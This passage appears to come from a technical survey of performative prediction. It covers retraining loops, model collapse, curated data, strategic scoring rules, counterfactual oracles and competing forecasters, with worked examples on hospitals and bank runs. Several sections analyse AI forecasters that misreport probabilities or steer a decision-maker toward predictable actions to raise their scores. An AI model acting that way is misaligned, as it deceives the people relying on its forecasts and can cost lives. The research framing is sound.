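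The text experiments above used models with at most 126 million parameters, far fewer than current models have, so they are better evidence of how the mechanism works than of how large its effect is today. Work from 2026 studies the kinds of training that developers now use. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) examines recursive self-training in models that write code. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) examines models that generate instructions for training their successors. Its remedy is to identify the skills at which a model fails, generate new examples for them, and add noise that pushes the generator away from its most probable outputs. This targets the same narrowing that removed answer C from the small example.

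### When people keep what they like

People rarely publish a random sample of a model's output. Midjourney, an image generator, offers four pictures for each request, and users enlarge the one they prefer. Ferbach and colleagues note that the public dataset JourneyDB contains only the enlarged pictures, so a model trained on it learns from users' choices.

Suppose a model draws in two styles, A and B, and users see two pictures at a time and keep one. If the pictures differ in style, they keep A 55% of the time. Let p be A's share. Both pictures are in style A with probability p², and they differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so the next model's share is

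p_next = p² + 0.55 × 2p(1 − p) = p + 0.1p(1 − p).

This is a replicator step in which A has an advantage of 0.1 over B. A's share starts at one half and exceeds 90% after 22 rounds and 99% after 45, even though nearly half of all choices favour B.

Ferbach and colleagues proved the general result. Each output x has a reward r(x), and users choose among K outputs with probabilities proportional to e^(r(x)). Unless all outputs have the same reward, the average of e^(r(x)) rises every round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. The model therefore converges to the outputs with the highest reward among those the first model could produce. If several tie, they keep their original proportions in theory, but with finite samples chance would gradually eliminate all but one.

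As K grows, each round multiplies an output's share by e^(r(x)) and rescales. After t rounds, the result matches what reinforcement learning from human feedback (a standard way to train models on people's ratings) would produce with a penalty of 1/t for departing from the original model. Retraining alone weakens this penalty every round.

To test the theorem, Ferbach and colleagues retrained an image model for ten rounds. In each round it generated 50,000 pictures, and a simulated user kept 2,500. When the user preferred aeroplanes, the model ended up drawing almost nothing else. When the user preferred pictures that an image classifier recognised confidently, whatever their subject, the mix of subjects also became more and more uneven, because some subjects are easier to recognise.

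Mixing in real data limits the drift but doesn't remove it. In the example with two styles, if human pictures are evenly split between the styles, A's share settles at 52% when they make up half of each training set and at 69% when they make up a tenth. In the image experiment, when a third of the training set was synthetic, the mix of subjects stayed roughly even while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

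*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) tested a loop in which some users chose pictures to mislead the model, and found that a limited amount of real data did not prevent the damage.

Selection can also remove outputs before anyone learns their value. *NOVA* (2026) considers models that search for new knowledge and retrain on the results that a checker accepts. Such a model can stop producing some candidates before it has discovered them. Anchoring it to a fixed base distribution prevents this by keeping those candidates likely enough that the model eventually finds them.

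### Tastes that follow the model

Users may come to like what they often see. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that retrains on the outputs users select while their preferences drift towards its average output. Without reference data, any single output with distinct features can take over if it starts with a large enough advantage in both the model and users' preferences. As in the credit loop with strong positive feedback, the starting point determines the outcome.

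With enough reference data, the limit is unique whatever the initial model and preferences. The proof uses a bound on how much one round of selection can magnify the difference between two models. Because that bound is never below 6, the proof works only if synthetic data makes up less than a sixth of the training set, or less than 1% if users are moderately choosy. Like the condition in the credit simulation, this may be far stricter than necessary. With two styles and fixed tastes, human data making up a tenth of the training set was enough for a single stable limit.

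### Users who adapt to an assistant

*When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) cites research which found that users also adapt to a model, adjusting their prompts to get better answers and using it less after seeing it make mistakes. A developer who retrains on these conversations learns from behaviour that the previous model shaped.

Banihashem, Collina and colleagues analyse this loop in *Failure Modes in AI Retraining Dynamics*. They consider a favourable case, where the assistant and its users want the same thing. Users choose their prompts strategically, but the prompts only partly reveal what they want. The developer retrains greedily, which means always using the answer that looks best on the data so far and never trying another just to learn about it.

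They find two ways for this to go wrong:

- The system can settle on a poor outcome because it explored too little. This happens with positive probability in every version of their model.
- In some versions, the system deteriorates and converges to an outcome that is strictly worse than where it started.

For an example of poor exploration, suppose most users who type "summarise this" would prefer a list, but the first few who received one happened to dislike it, so the assistant switches to paragraphs. Users who want a list learn to ask for one explicitly, so those who still type the short prompt are mostly happy with paragraphs. The new data therefore support the assistant's choice, and everyone who wants a list has to keep typing the longer prompt.

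Hardt's formula assumes that the best answer to each prompt stays the same, even if the frequency of prompts changes. That assumption can fail when users adapt, because the same words can come from people who want something else. There is then no fixed P* to converge to. Deterioration is the more serious failure, because the developer would have done better not to retrain.

### Text about AI systems

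Some training text describes AI systems. If a model learns from this text how AI systems behave, predictions of bad behaviour could help cause that behaviour.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on different amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against its developers' or users' intentions, noticeably increased misaligned behaviour. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. The later training that turns such a model into an assistant weakened these effects but did not eliminate them.

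Tice and colleagues varied the text and measured the model's behaviour, but nobody then wrote new text in response to that behaviour, so the experiment covers only one turn of the loop. The feedback coefficient of the full loop is the effect of text on behaviour multiplied by the effect of behaviour on the next round of text, and they measured only the first. As in the loop with a single forecast, successive models would settle if the coefficient were between −1 and 1.

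## Whether the limit is benign

If retraining converges, its limit is a stable predictor. That limit is benign if the predictor is accurate about the outcomes it influences, its loss is near the lowest attainable, and the people affected are no worse off. These conditions can conflict because the forecast with the lowest loss sometimes does the most harm.

### How far the stable predictor is from the best one

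Perdomo and colleagues proved that the distance between any stable predictor and any optimal one is at most

2Lε/γ,

where ε is the sensitivity, γ is the strong convexity, and L is the most the loss can change per unit change in the data. Call the distance d.

1. On the data that the stable predictor induces, no predictor has a lower loss than the stable one. By strong convexity, the optimal predictor's loss on those data is higher by at least γd²/2.
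2. The data that the optimal predictor induces are at most εd away. Switching to them can lower the optimal predictor's loss by at most Lεd.
3. When each predictor faces its own data, the optimal one does at least as well as the stable one. The reduction in step 2 must therefore cover the excess in step 1, so Lεd is at least γd²/2. Dividing by γd/2 gives the bound.

For a single probability under squared loss, L is 1 and β and γ are both 2, so the bound equals the feedback ratio ρ. Two probabilities can differ by at most 1, so the bound rules nothing out once ρ reaches 1. In the credit loop with b = 1.5, a forecast of 0.4 is stable, although the optimal forecasts are 0 and 1. The bound allows a distance of up to 1.5 between stable and optimal forecasts.

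The bound can be loose even below that point. For the biased coin, whose sensitivity is b, with μ = b = 0.2, the stable predictor, μ/(1 − b), and the optimal one, μ/(1 − 2b), are only 0.08 apart, while the bound is 0.2. In the table, μ stays at 0.2 while the feedback gets stronger, and θ is kept between −1/2 and 1/2 so that every announcement is a probability. The percentages are for a coin marked +1.

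| b | Stable forecast | Optimal forecast | Heads after optimal forecast | Loss, stable | Loss, optimal | Distance | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 75% | 83% | 77% | 0.188 | 0.183 | 0.08 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 83% | 100% | 90% | 0.139 | 0.100 | 0.17 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 90% | 100% | 95% | 0.090 | 0.050 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

The bound keeps rising with b, but the gap between the two predictors' forecasts grows and then shrinks to zero, because at b = 0.6 both predict heads with probability 1 and are correct.

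Perdomo and colleagues also bound the difference in loss, by 2Lε(L′ + Lε)/γ, where L′ is the steepest slope of the loss in the parameters. For the coin with b = 0.2, the bound is 0.44. This is useless, because an accurate forecast of a coin never has an expected squared loss above 0.25. The true difference is 0.004. At b = 0.01 the bound is 0.02, which is informative, so the result is reassuring mainly when feedback is weak.

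A trainer could aim directly for the optimal predictor, but that is harder. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the loss can be concave once it includes the predictor's own effect, even if retraining converges. For the coin, this loss is concave when b is above 1/2. With μ = 0.02 and b = 0.6, a trainer who follows the slope downhill from θ = −0.2 ends at θ = −1/2, where the loss is 0.22, although the loss at θ = 1/2 is 0.18.

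### Forecasts that change the spread of outcomes

Under squared loss, the stable and optimal predictors coincide if forecasts shift only the average outcome, as they did for the single forecast and the competing hedge funds. Kabra and Patel showed that retraining can settle on a predictor much worse than the optimal one if forecasts also change the spread of outcomes.

Let the average outcome be a + bθ, and let its standard deviation be s₀ + sθ. Retraining converges to the usual stable forecast, a/(1 − b), because the best forecast under squared loss is the average whatever the spread. Kabra and Patel proved that its loss exceeds the optimal loss by a fraction

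s²/(1 − b)².

For example, a published forecast that a share price will rise may attract speculators, who push the price up and make it more volatile. Suppose that a forecast of θ percent leads to an average rise of 1 + 0.5θ percent, with a standard deviation of 0.5 + 0.5θ. The stable forecast is 2%, which is right on average, but the standard deviation is then 1.5 and the expected squared error is 2.25. A forecast of 0.5% leads to an average rise of 1.25%, so it is too low by 0.75 on average, but the standard deviation is also only 0.75 and the expected squared error is 1.125, half as large. If the average rise were 1 + 0.9θ percent instead, the stable forecast's expected squared error would be 26 times the lowest possible.

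Kabra and Patel call such cases a catastrophic failure of retraining. That description is fair for large s and for b close to 1, but the excess is 1% when b = 0.5 and s = 0.05.

They also found a penalty on large forecasts that makes retraining converge to the optimal forecast. In the share example, the penalty adds 1.5θ² to the squared error. Calculating it requires all four constants of the response, and a trainer who knew those could calculate the optimal forecast without retraining. The stable forecast is also more useful than the optimal one to an investor who wants to know how much the price will rise.

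### When a higher score rewards a false forecast

Retraining does not account for the new predictor's effect on the data, but a person or AI system trying to get the best score may account for it.

A scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a higher expected score than the true probability. It is strictly proper, like the rules in the earlier examples, if every other forecast has a lower expected score. The quadratic rule, 1 − (y − p)² for a forecast p and an outcome y of 0 or 1, is strictly proper. So is the logarithmic rule, which gives the logarithm of the probability the forecaster assigned to what happened.

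These definitions assume that the forecast does not affect the outcome. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues studied what happens when it does. Let f(p) be the probability of the event after a forecast of p, and let G(p) be the expected score of an honest forecaster when the true probability is p. G is convex for every proper rule. Setting the slope of the forecaster's expected score to zero shows that the best forecast, unless it is 0 or 1, satisfies

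p − f(p) = f′(p) · G′(p)/G″(p).

The left side is the forecast's error. It grows with f′, the forecaster's influence, and with G′, the gain from making the event easier to predict. It shrinks with G″, the penalty for misreporting. Under the quadratic rule the right side is f′(p)(p − 1/2), so forecasters exaggerate when their forecasts are self-fulfilling and understate when they are self-negating.

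An honest forecast has an error of zero, so it can be the best one only if the forecaster has no influence at that point or the slope of G is zero there. Under the quadratic rule, the slope is zero at 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, for a smooth response drawn at random from a broad class, the best forecast is almost never honest, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of zero.

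Even a small influence can produce a large error. Suppose that a forecast of p gives the event a probability of f(p) = 0.625 + 0.25p, so each percentage point added to the forecast raises the event's probability by a quarter of a point. The only honest forecast is 83.3%, but the best-scoring forecast is 100%, after which the event happens 87.5% of the time.

Oesterheld and colleagues simulated linear responses like this one, with slopes between 0 and 1. Under the quadratic rule, the largest error is half the slope for slopes below 0.5, so it can approach 25 percentage points. The largest error shrinks at steeper slopes, because the event's probability follows the forecast so closely that most forecasts are nearly correct.

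A second simulation used 1,000 random linear responses for events with five possible outcomes, and the calculation finished for 948 of them. The best-scoring forecast was off by 0.1 on average, measured as the straight-line distance between the forecast and actual probabilities. An error of that size could mean, for example, that the forecast was about 7 percentage points too high for one outcome and 7 too low for another. A quarter of the errors were above 0.138. Because the responses were generated at random rather than taken from a real setting, the simulations show that serious misreporting is possible with ordinary-looking responses, but not how often it occurs.

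### Can a better scoring rule restore honesty?

For yes-or-no events, a different scoring rule can make the error as small as one likes. The ratio G′/G″ has to be small everywhere. Setting G′ = e^(Kp) makes the ratio 1/K, so a large K is enough. If the slope of the response is at most 0.5, K = 50 keeps the error within one percentage point.

But with this rule, a given small misreport lowers the expected score about 4,000 times as much near a probability of 2/3 as near 1/2. A company could hardly pay a human forecaster by this rule, and an AI system trained on it might learn little about events near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that the penalty for a misreport varies exponentially under every rule with such a guarantee. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response of a given strength.

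The alternative is to ignore the forecast's effect when choosing it, as retraining and low-regret forecasting do. If such forecasts converge, the forecast they converge to comes true. Treutlein and Hudson argue that an AI system trained on historical data may learn to forecast this way, because its predictions can't change those data and so training doesn't reward it for influencing events.

That habit may not last under other kinds of training. Treutlein and Hudson point out that reinforcement learning, which rewards whatever forecast scored well, selects for influence again. A developer who tried many training methods and kept the one with the lowest total loss in use would also select for influence. Hudson adds in *Joint Scoring Rules* (2025) that a system may have learned to search for high-scoring answers, and may then apply the same search where its forecasts affect the outcome.

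Replacing one influential forecaster with many small ones also reduces the error. If the published forecast is the average of 100 traders' forecasts, each trader has a hundredth of the influence, and the error shrinks in proportion. With a slope of 0.5 and the quadratic rule, the error is at most a quarter of a percentage point.

### Are the error margins right too?

Forecasters often publish a range instead of a single number. Conformal prediction is a standard way to make the range reliable. The forecaster sets some cases aside, finds the margin that covers 90% of their errors, and applies it to new cases. The range then contains the truth at least 90% of the time if the new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones. A predictor that changes the data can break this condition.

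In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro asked when such ranges can be valid for the stable predictor. Let v be the most that the probability of any event can change per unit change in the predictor. If v is below 1, valid ranges are possible, but the amount of data needed for a given precision is proportional to 1/(1 − v)². Compared with v = 0, that is four times as much data at v = 0.5 and a hundred times as much at v = 0.9.

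The factor comes from the feedback. If the average outcome is a + vθ when the forecast is θ, the stable forecast is a/(1 − v), so an error in estimating a grows by a factor of 1/(1 − v). Offsetting this takes 1/(1 − v)² times as much data. In the simulations, the sample size needed to bring coverage within two percentage points of the target was about 107/(1 − v)² + 97, which is around 200 cases without feedback, 525 at v = 0.5 and 1,290 at v = 0.7.

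If v is 1 or more, no method can guarantee valid and informative ranges in every world. The proof compares two worlds with a yes-or-no outcome. In the first, the chance of "yes" is always slightly above the forecast, up to a cap just below 1. In the second, it is always slightly below the forecast, down to a floor just above 0. The stable forecast is therefore near 1 in the first world, where the right answer is "yes", and near 0 in the second, where it is "no". But at any forecast the two worlds differ so little that the forecaster cannot tell them apart from the available sample, and must either list both answers or risk choosing the wrong one.

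This limit applies to guarantees about an equilibrium that the trainer may not have reached. A trainer who calibrates on fresh data collected under the current predictor still gets valid prediction ranges for that predictor, however strong the feedback. Mahrous and Di Pietro compared calibration on historical data with calibration after retraining, using credit data with simulated manipulation by borrowers. As manipulation became easier, coverage fell well below 90% for the ranges based on historical data, while the ranges calibrated after retraining stayed close to 90% but were much wider. These guarantees hold only on average over the whole population, so the ranges could still be too narrow for a particular group.

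### Two forecasts that both come true

Accuracy does not determine which of several self-fulfilling forecasts is better for people. In the newspaper example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a forecast of a bank run is self-fulfilling at 10%, 60% or 90%. As in the credit loop, the first forecast alone determines the outcome of retraining. If the newspaper starts at 50%, its forecast moves to 48%, 45% and 41%, and is within a percentage point of 10% after 11 rounds. If it starts at 70%, its forecast moves to 72%, 74% and 76%, and is within a percentage point of 90% after 12 rounds.

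| Forecast | Probability of a run | Expected squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The 10% and 90% forecasts are equally accurate and have the same loss, although a run is nine times as likely after the 90% forecast. A newspaper would get the lowest loss by forecasting a 100% chance of a run, which would make the bank's collapse more likely than any honest forecast would.

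The exponential rule that nearly restores honesty would not help the depositors, because it gives honest forecasts higher scores when the event is more probable. The newspaper would announce a roughly 90% chance that the bank will fail. If the question were whether the bank will survive, the same rule would favour a 90% chance of survival. Whoever words the question would therefore decide, perhaps without noticing, whether the bank survives.

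Treutlein and Hudson consider a forecaster safer if they ignore the forecast's influence on the outcome, since nobody is then choosing among self-fulfilling forecasts to serve some other aim. But an arbitrary starting point can still lead to a harmful result, as when a newspaper that starts forecasting during a panic keeps the panic going.

### A hospital that acts on a threshold

Hudson describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients with a predicted risk of death above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. If the forecast is 90%, these patients get extra care and 20% die. Retraining then lowers the forecast to 20%, so the extra care stops and 90% die. Each retraining moves the forecast across the threshold, and no forecast is stable.

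| Forecasting method | Patients who get extra care | Deaths | Expected squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on the latest data | half | 55% | 0.62 |
| Retraining on all past data | about 29% | 70% | 0.21 |
| Always 70% | none | 90% | 0.13 |
| Always 71% | all | 20% | 0.42 |

The optimal forecast is exactly 70%. It is the highest forecast that doesn't trigger the extra care, so among the forecasts that lead to a 90% death rate, it is the closest to that rate. Hudson uses the case to show that a predictor trained to be optimal would cause the most deaths.

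Retraining on all past data stops the large swings, as it did for the traffic forecasts, and the pooled forecast settles near 70%. But the overall death rate stays at 70% only because the forecast is at or below the threshold in five rounds out of seven. This leaves the patients worse off than the endless cycle does, even though the loss is only a third as large.

A forecast of a 71% risk of death saves the most patients, but it is off by 51 percentage points. It still has a lower loss than the endless cycle, but the two methods with the lowest losses cause the most deaths. The problem is the rule for assigning care based on forecasts. The hospital needs to know how much extra care would help, and it cannot learn that from a single predicted risk of death.

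### Can a small push lead to certainty?

Predict-O-Matic is an imaginary machine that answers any question about the future. Abram Demski introduced it in a parable, and people have since used it to debate whether an AI system built only to predict would come to steer events. John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that it would not do so by default. He reasoned that the machine has no special knowledge of itself, and that it would need extra machinery to check how the world will react to a forecast and to search for one that stays accurate after that reaction.

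In a comment on that post, Vanessa Kosoy described a machine that needs neither. It predicts either A or B each time, choosing B as often as its past data suggest B will occur. After a prediction of A, A happens 99% of the time. After a prediction of B, B always happens. If the machine predicts B with frequency θ, then B occurs with frequency

θ + 0.01(1 − θ) = 0.01 + 0.99θ.

This is always above θ unless θ is 1, so the machine ends up predicting B every time. The loop has the same form as the one with a single forecast, with a = 0.01 and b = 0.99. Since b is below 1, the limit is the same from every starting point. If outcome B were a bank run, a machine that began by predicting a calm bank almost every day would still end up predicting a run every day.

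The argument is correct, but the limit depends on predictions of B never failing. If they failed once in a thousand times, the machine would settle at predicting B 91% of the time, and if they failed as often as predictions of A, 50% of the time. The drift can also be extremely slow. A machine that retrains on plenty of new data each round halves the frequency of A in 69 rounds. If it pools all past data, halving takes about 10³⁰ times as many rounds as it has already run, so in practice the early data determine how often it predicts A.

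Demski added a case with stronger feedback, in which a person often asks the machine what they will do next and tends to follow the answer. The person becomes more predictable, the machine learns the new pattern, and the person's behaviour becomes more regular still. The forecasts become self-fulfilling, although nobody intended this.

Maxwell conceded much of this in a follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*. If operators keep asking the same question and give the machine its earlier answers, its answers will change until one comes true, and then stay the same. Two machines with no model of themselves could also settle on a self-fulfilling answer by learning from each other's forecasts. The earlier results on retraining support the follow-up's view, since repeated retraining is a search for a stable predictor whether or not the predictor has a model of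 itself.

### Forecasts for a world that ignores them

One remedy is to forecast what would happen if nobody read the forecast. In Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle, a device hides a small random share of the forecasts, and the AI system earns a score only for those. Since nobody reads the scored forecasts, the system cannot improve its score by influencing anyone. Maxwell suggests asking the system to assume that people ignore its answer and those of any similar system.

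This would work well in the hospital. Without a forecast, the patients would get no extra care and 90% would die. The system therefore forecasts 90%, the hospital provides the extra care, and deaths fall to 20%. The forecast overstates the actual death rate but correctly gives the rate without the extra care.

Hiding forecasts harms the patients they are about. If the device hides 1% of forecasts, then 100 out of 10,000 patients go without extra care, and 70 of them die who would have lived with it. Only those 100 patients' outcomes can train the system, so it learns a hundred times more slowly than it would if it could use all 10,000.

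The remedy fails when people need to know how others will respond to the prediction. For example, a country road would be clear if nobody read the traffic forecast, but if the forecast says the road will be clear, every driver takes it and it jams.

### Forecasts for each possible action

A decision-maker can also ask for a separate forecast for each action. The hospital would ask for the risk of death with extra care and without it, then choose. The forecaster no longer has to predict how the hospital will react, because each forecast is conditional on a particular action.

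However, a forecaster can lie about the effects of the actions. Only the forecast for the chosen action is scored, so a forecaster gains by steering the hospital to the action whose result is easiest to predict. Under squared loss, an honest forecast has an expected loss of 0.09 without extra care and 0.16 with it, so the forecaster does best by claiming that care would raise the risk above 90%, which leads the hospital to withhold it. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this when there is one forecaster and the decision-maker always picks the action that looks best.

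Hudson solves the problem with two forecasters, each of whom gets their own score minus the other's. Steering the hospital to an easier case raises both scores equally, so neither forecaster benefits. The hospital believes the more favourable of the two forecasts for each action.

Suppose one forecaster falsely predicts a 95% death rate with extra care, while the other honestly predicts 20%. The hospital believes the second and provides the care, and the liar finishes 0.56 behind. If both tell the same lie, either can gain 0.56 by switching to the truth. Praising a bad action does not help a forecaster either, because the hospital would take that action and the outcome would expose the error. Hudson proved that the decision-maker takes the best action in every equilibrium, and that among rules that treat outcomes alike, only this kind of competition achieves this.

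Hudson tested the scheme on neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. A network trained without a competitor became more accurate about the chosen actions by steering the decision-maker to predictable ones. Its accuracy across all actions rose early and then fell, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With competition, both the accuracy across all actions and the decision-maker's results kept improving. Pairing a network that had already learned to manipulate with a slightly different copy of itself also removed the manipulation faster than just removing the reward for it.

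There are several costs and gaps:

- The proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities. Forecasters with different information remain an open problem.
- Nobody observes what would have happened under the other actions, so forecasts for those may be false. The decision-maker can correct this by sometimes choosing another acceptable action at random, and then some patients get the second-best treatment.
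- The actions must be specific. If a diner asks only which restaurant to choose, the forecasts can still influence what they order. Hudson shows that the decision-maker can search a long list by repeatedly halving it, so 1,000 actions take about ten comparisons.

The scheme also needs a decision-maker who can commit to acting on a pair of forecasts, such as a hospital. Thousands of depositors who each decide whether to withdraw their money cannot make that commitment.

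### Changing the response

For the depositors, the more promising remedy is to change how outcomes respond to forecasts, so that only a good forecast can come true. Treutlein and Hudson see this option as an advantage of forecasters who ignore their own influence. Such a forecaster can settle only on a forecast that comes true, so if there is only one and it is safe, the outcome is safe too.

A small change to the bank's response curve can leave 10% as the only forecast that comes true, eliminating 60% and 90%. Deposit insurance might make the probability of a run a weighted average, with 95% of the weight on the old response and 5% on a fixed probability of 10%. A newspaper that was forecasting 90% then comes within a percentage point of 10% after 30 rounds of retraining. So little insurance is enough because, between forecasts of 60% and 90%, the old curve was never more than about two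 percentage points above the diagonal. If panic rose more steeply with the forecast, more insurance would be needed, and a regulator would have to know the response to forecasts that no newspaper has yet published.

Mahrous and Di Pietro similarly advise weakening the link between predictions and decisions when feedback is too strong. Taken to the extreme in the hospital, this would mean that doctors ignored the forecasts. Retraining would then settle immediately on a forecast of 90% mortality. That forecast would be accurate and no other would have a lower loss, but 90% of the patients would die.

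Lowering the threshold from 70% to 15% works much better. Any forecast above 15% now brings extra care, after which 20% of the patients die, so 20% is the only correct forecast. Retraining reaches it within two rounds from any start, no forecast has a lower loss in this world, and the patients get the care that helps them. The limit passes all three tests. But the hospital must know in advance roughly how well the care works, because the forecast would cycle again with a threshold of 25%. It also needs enough staff and beds, because every other patient with a forecast between 15% and 70% would now get extra care.
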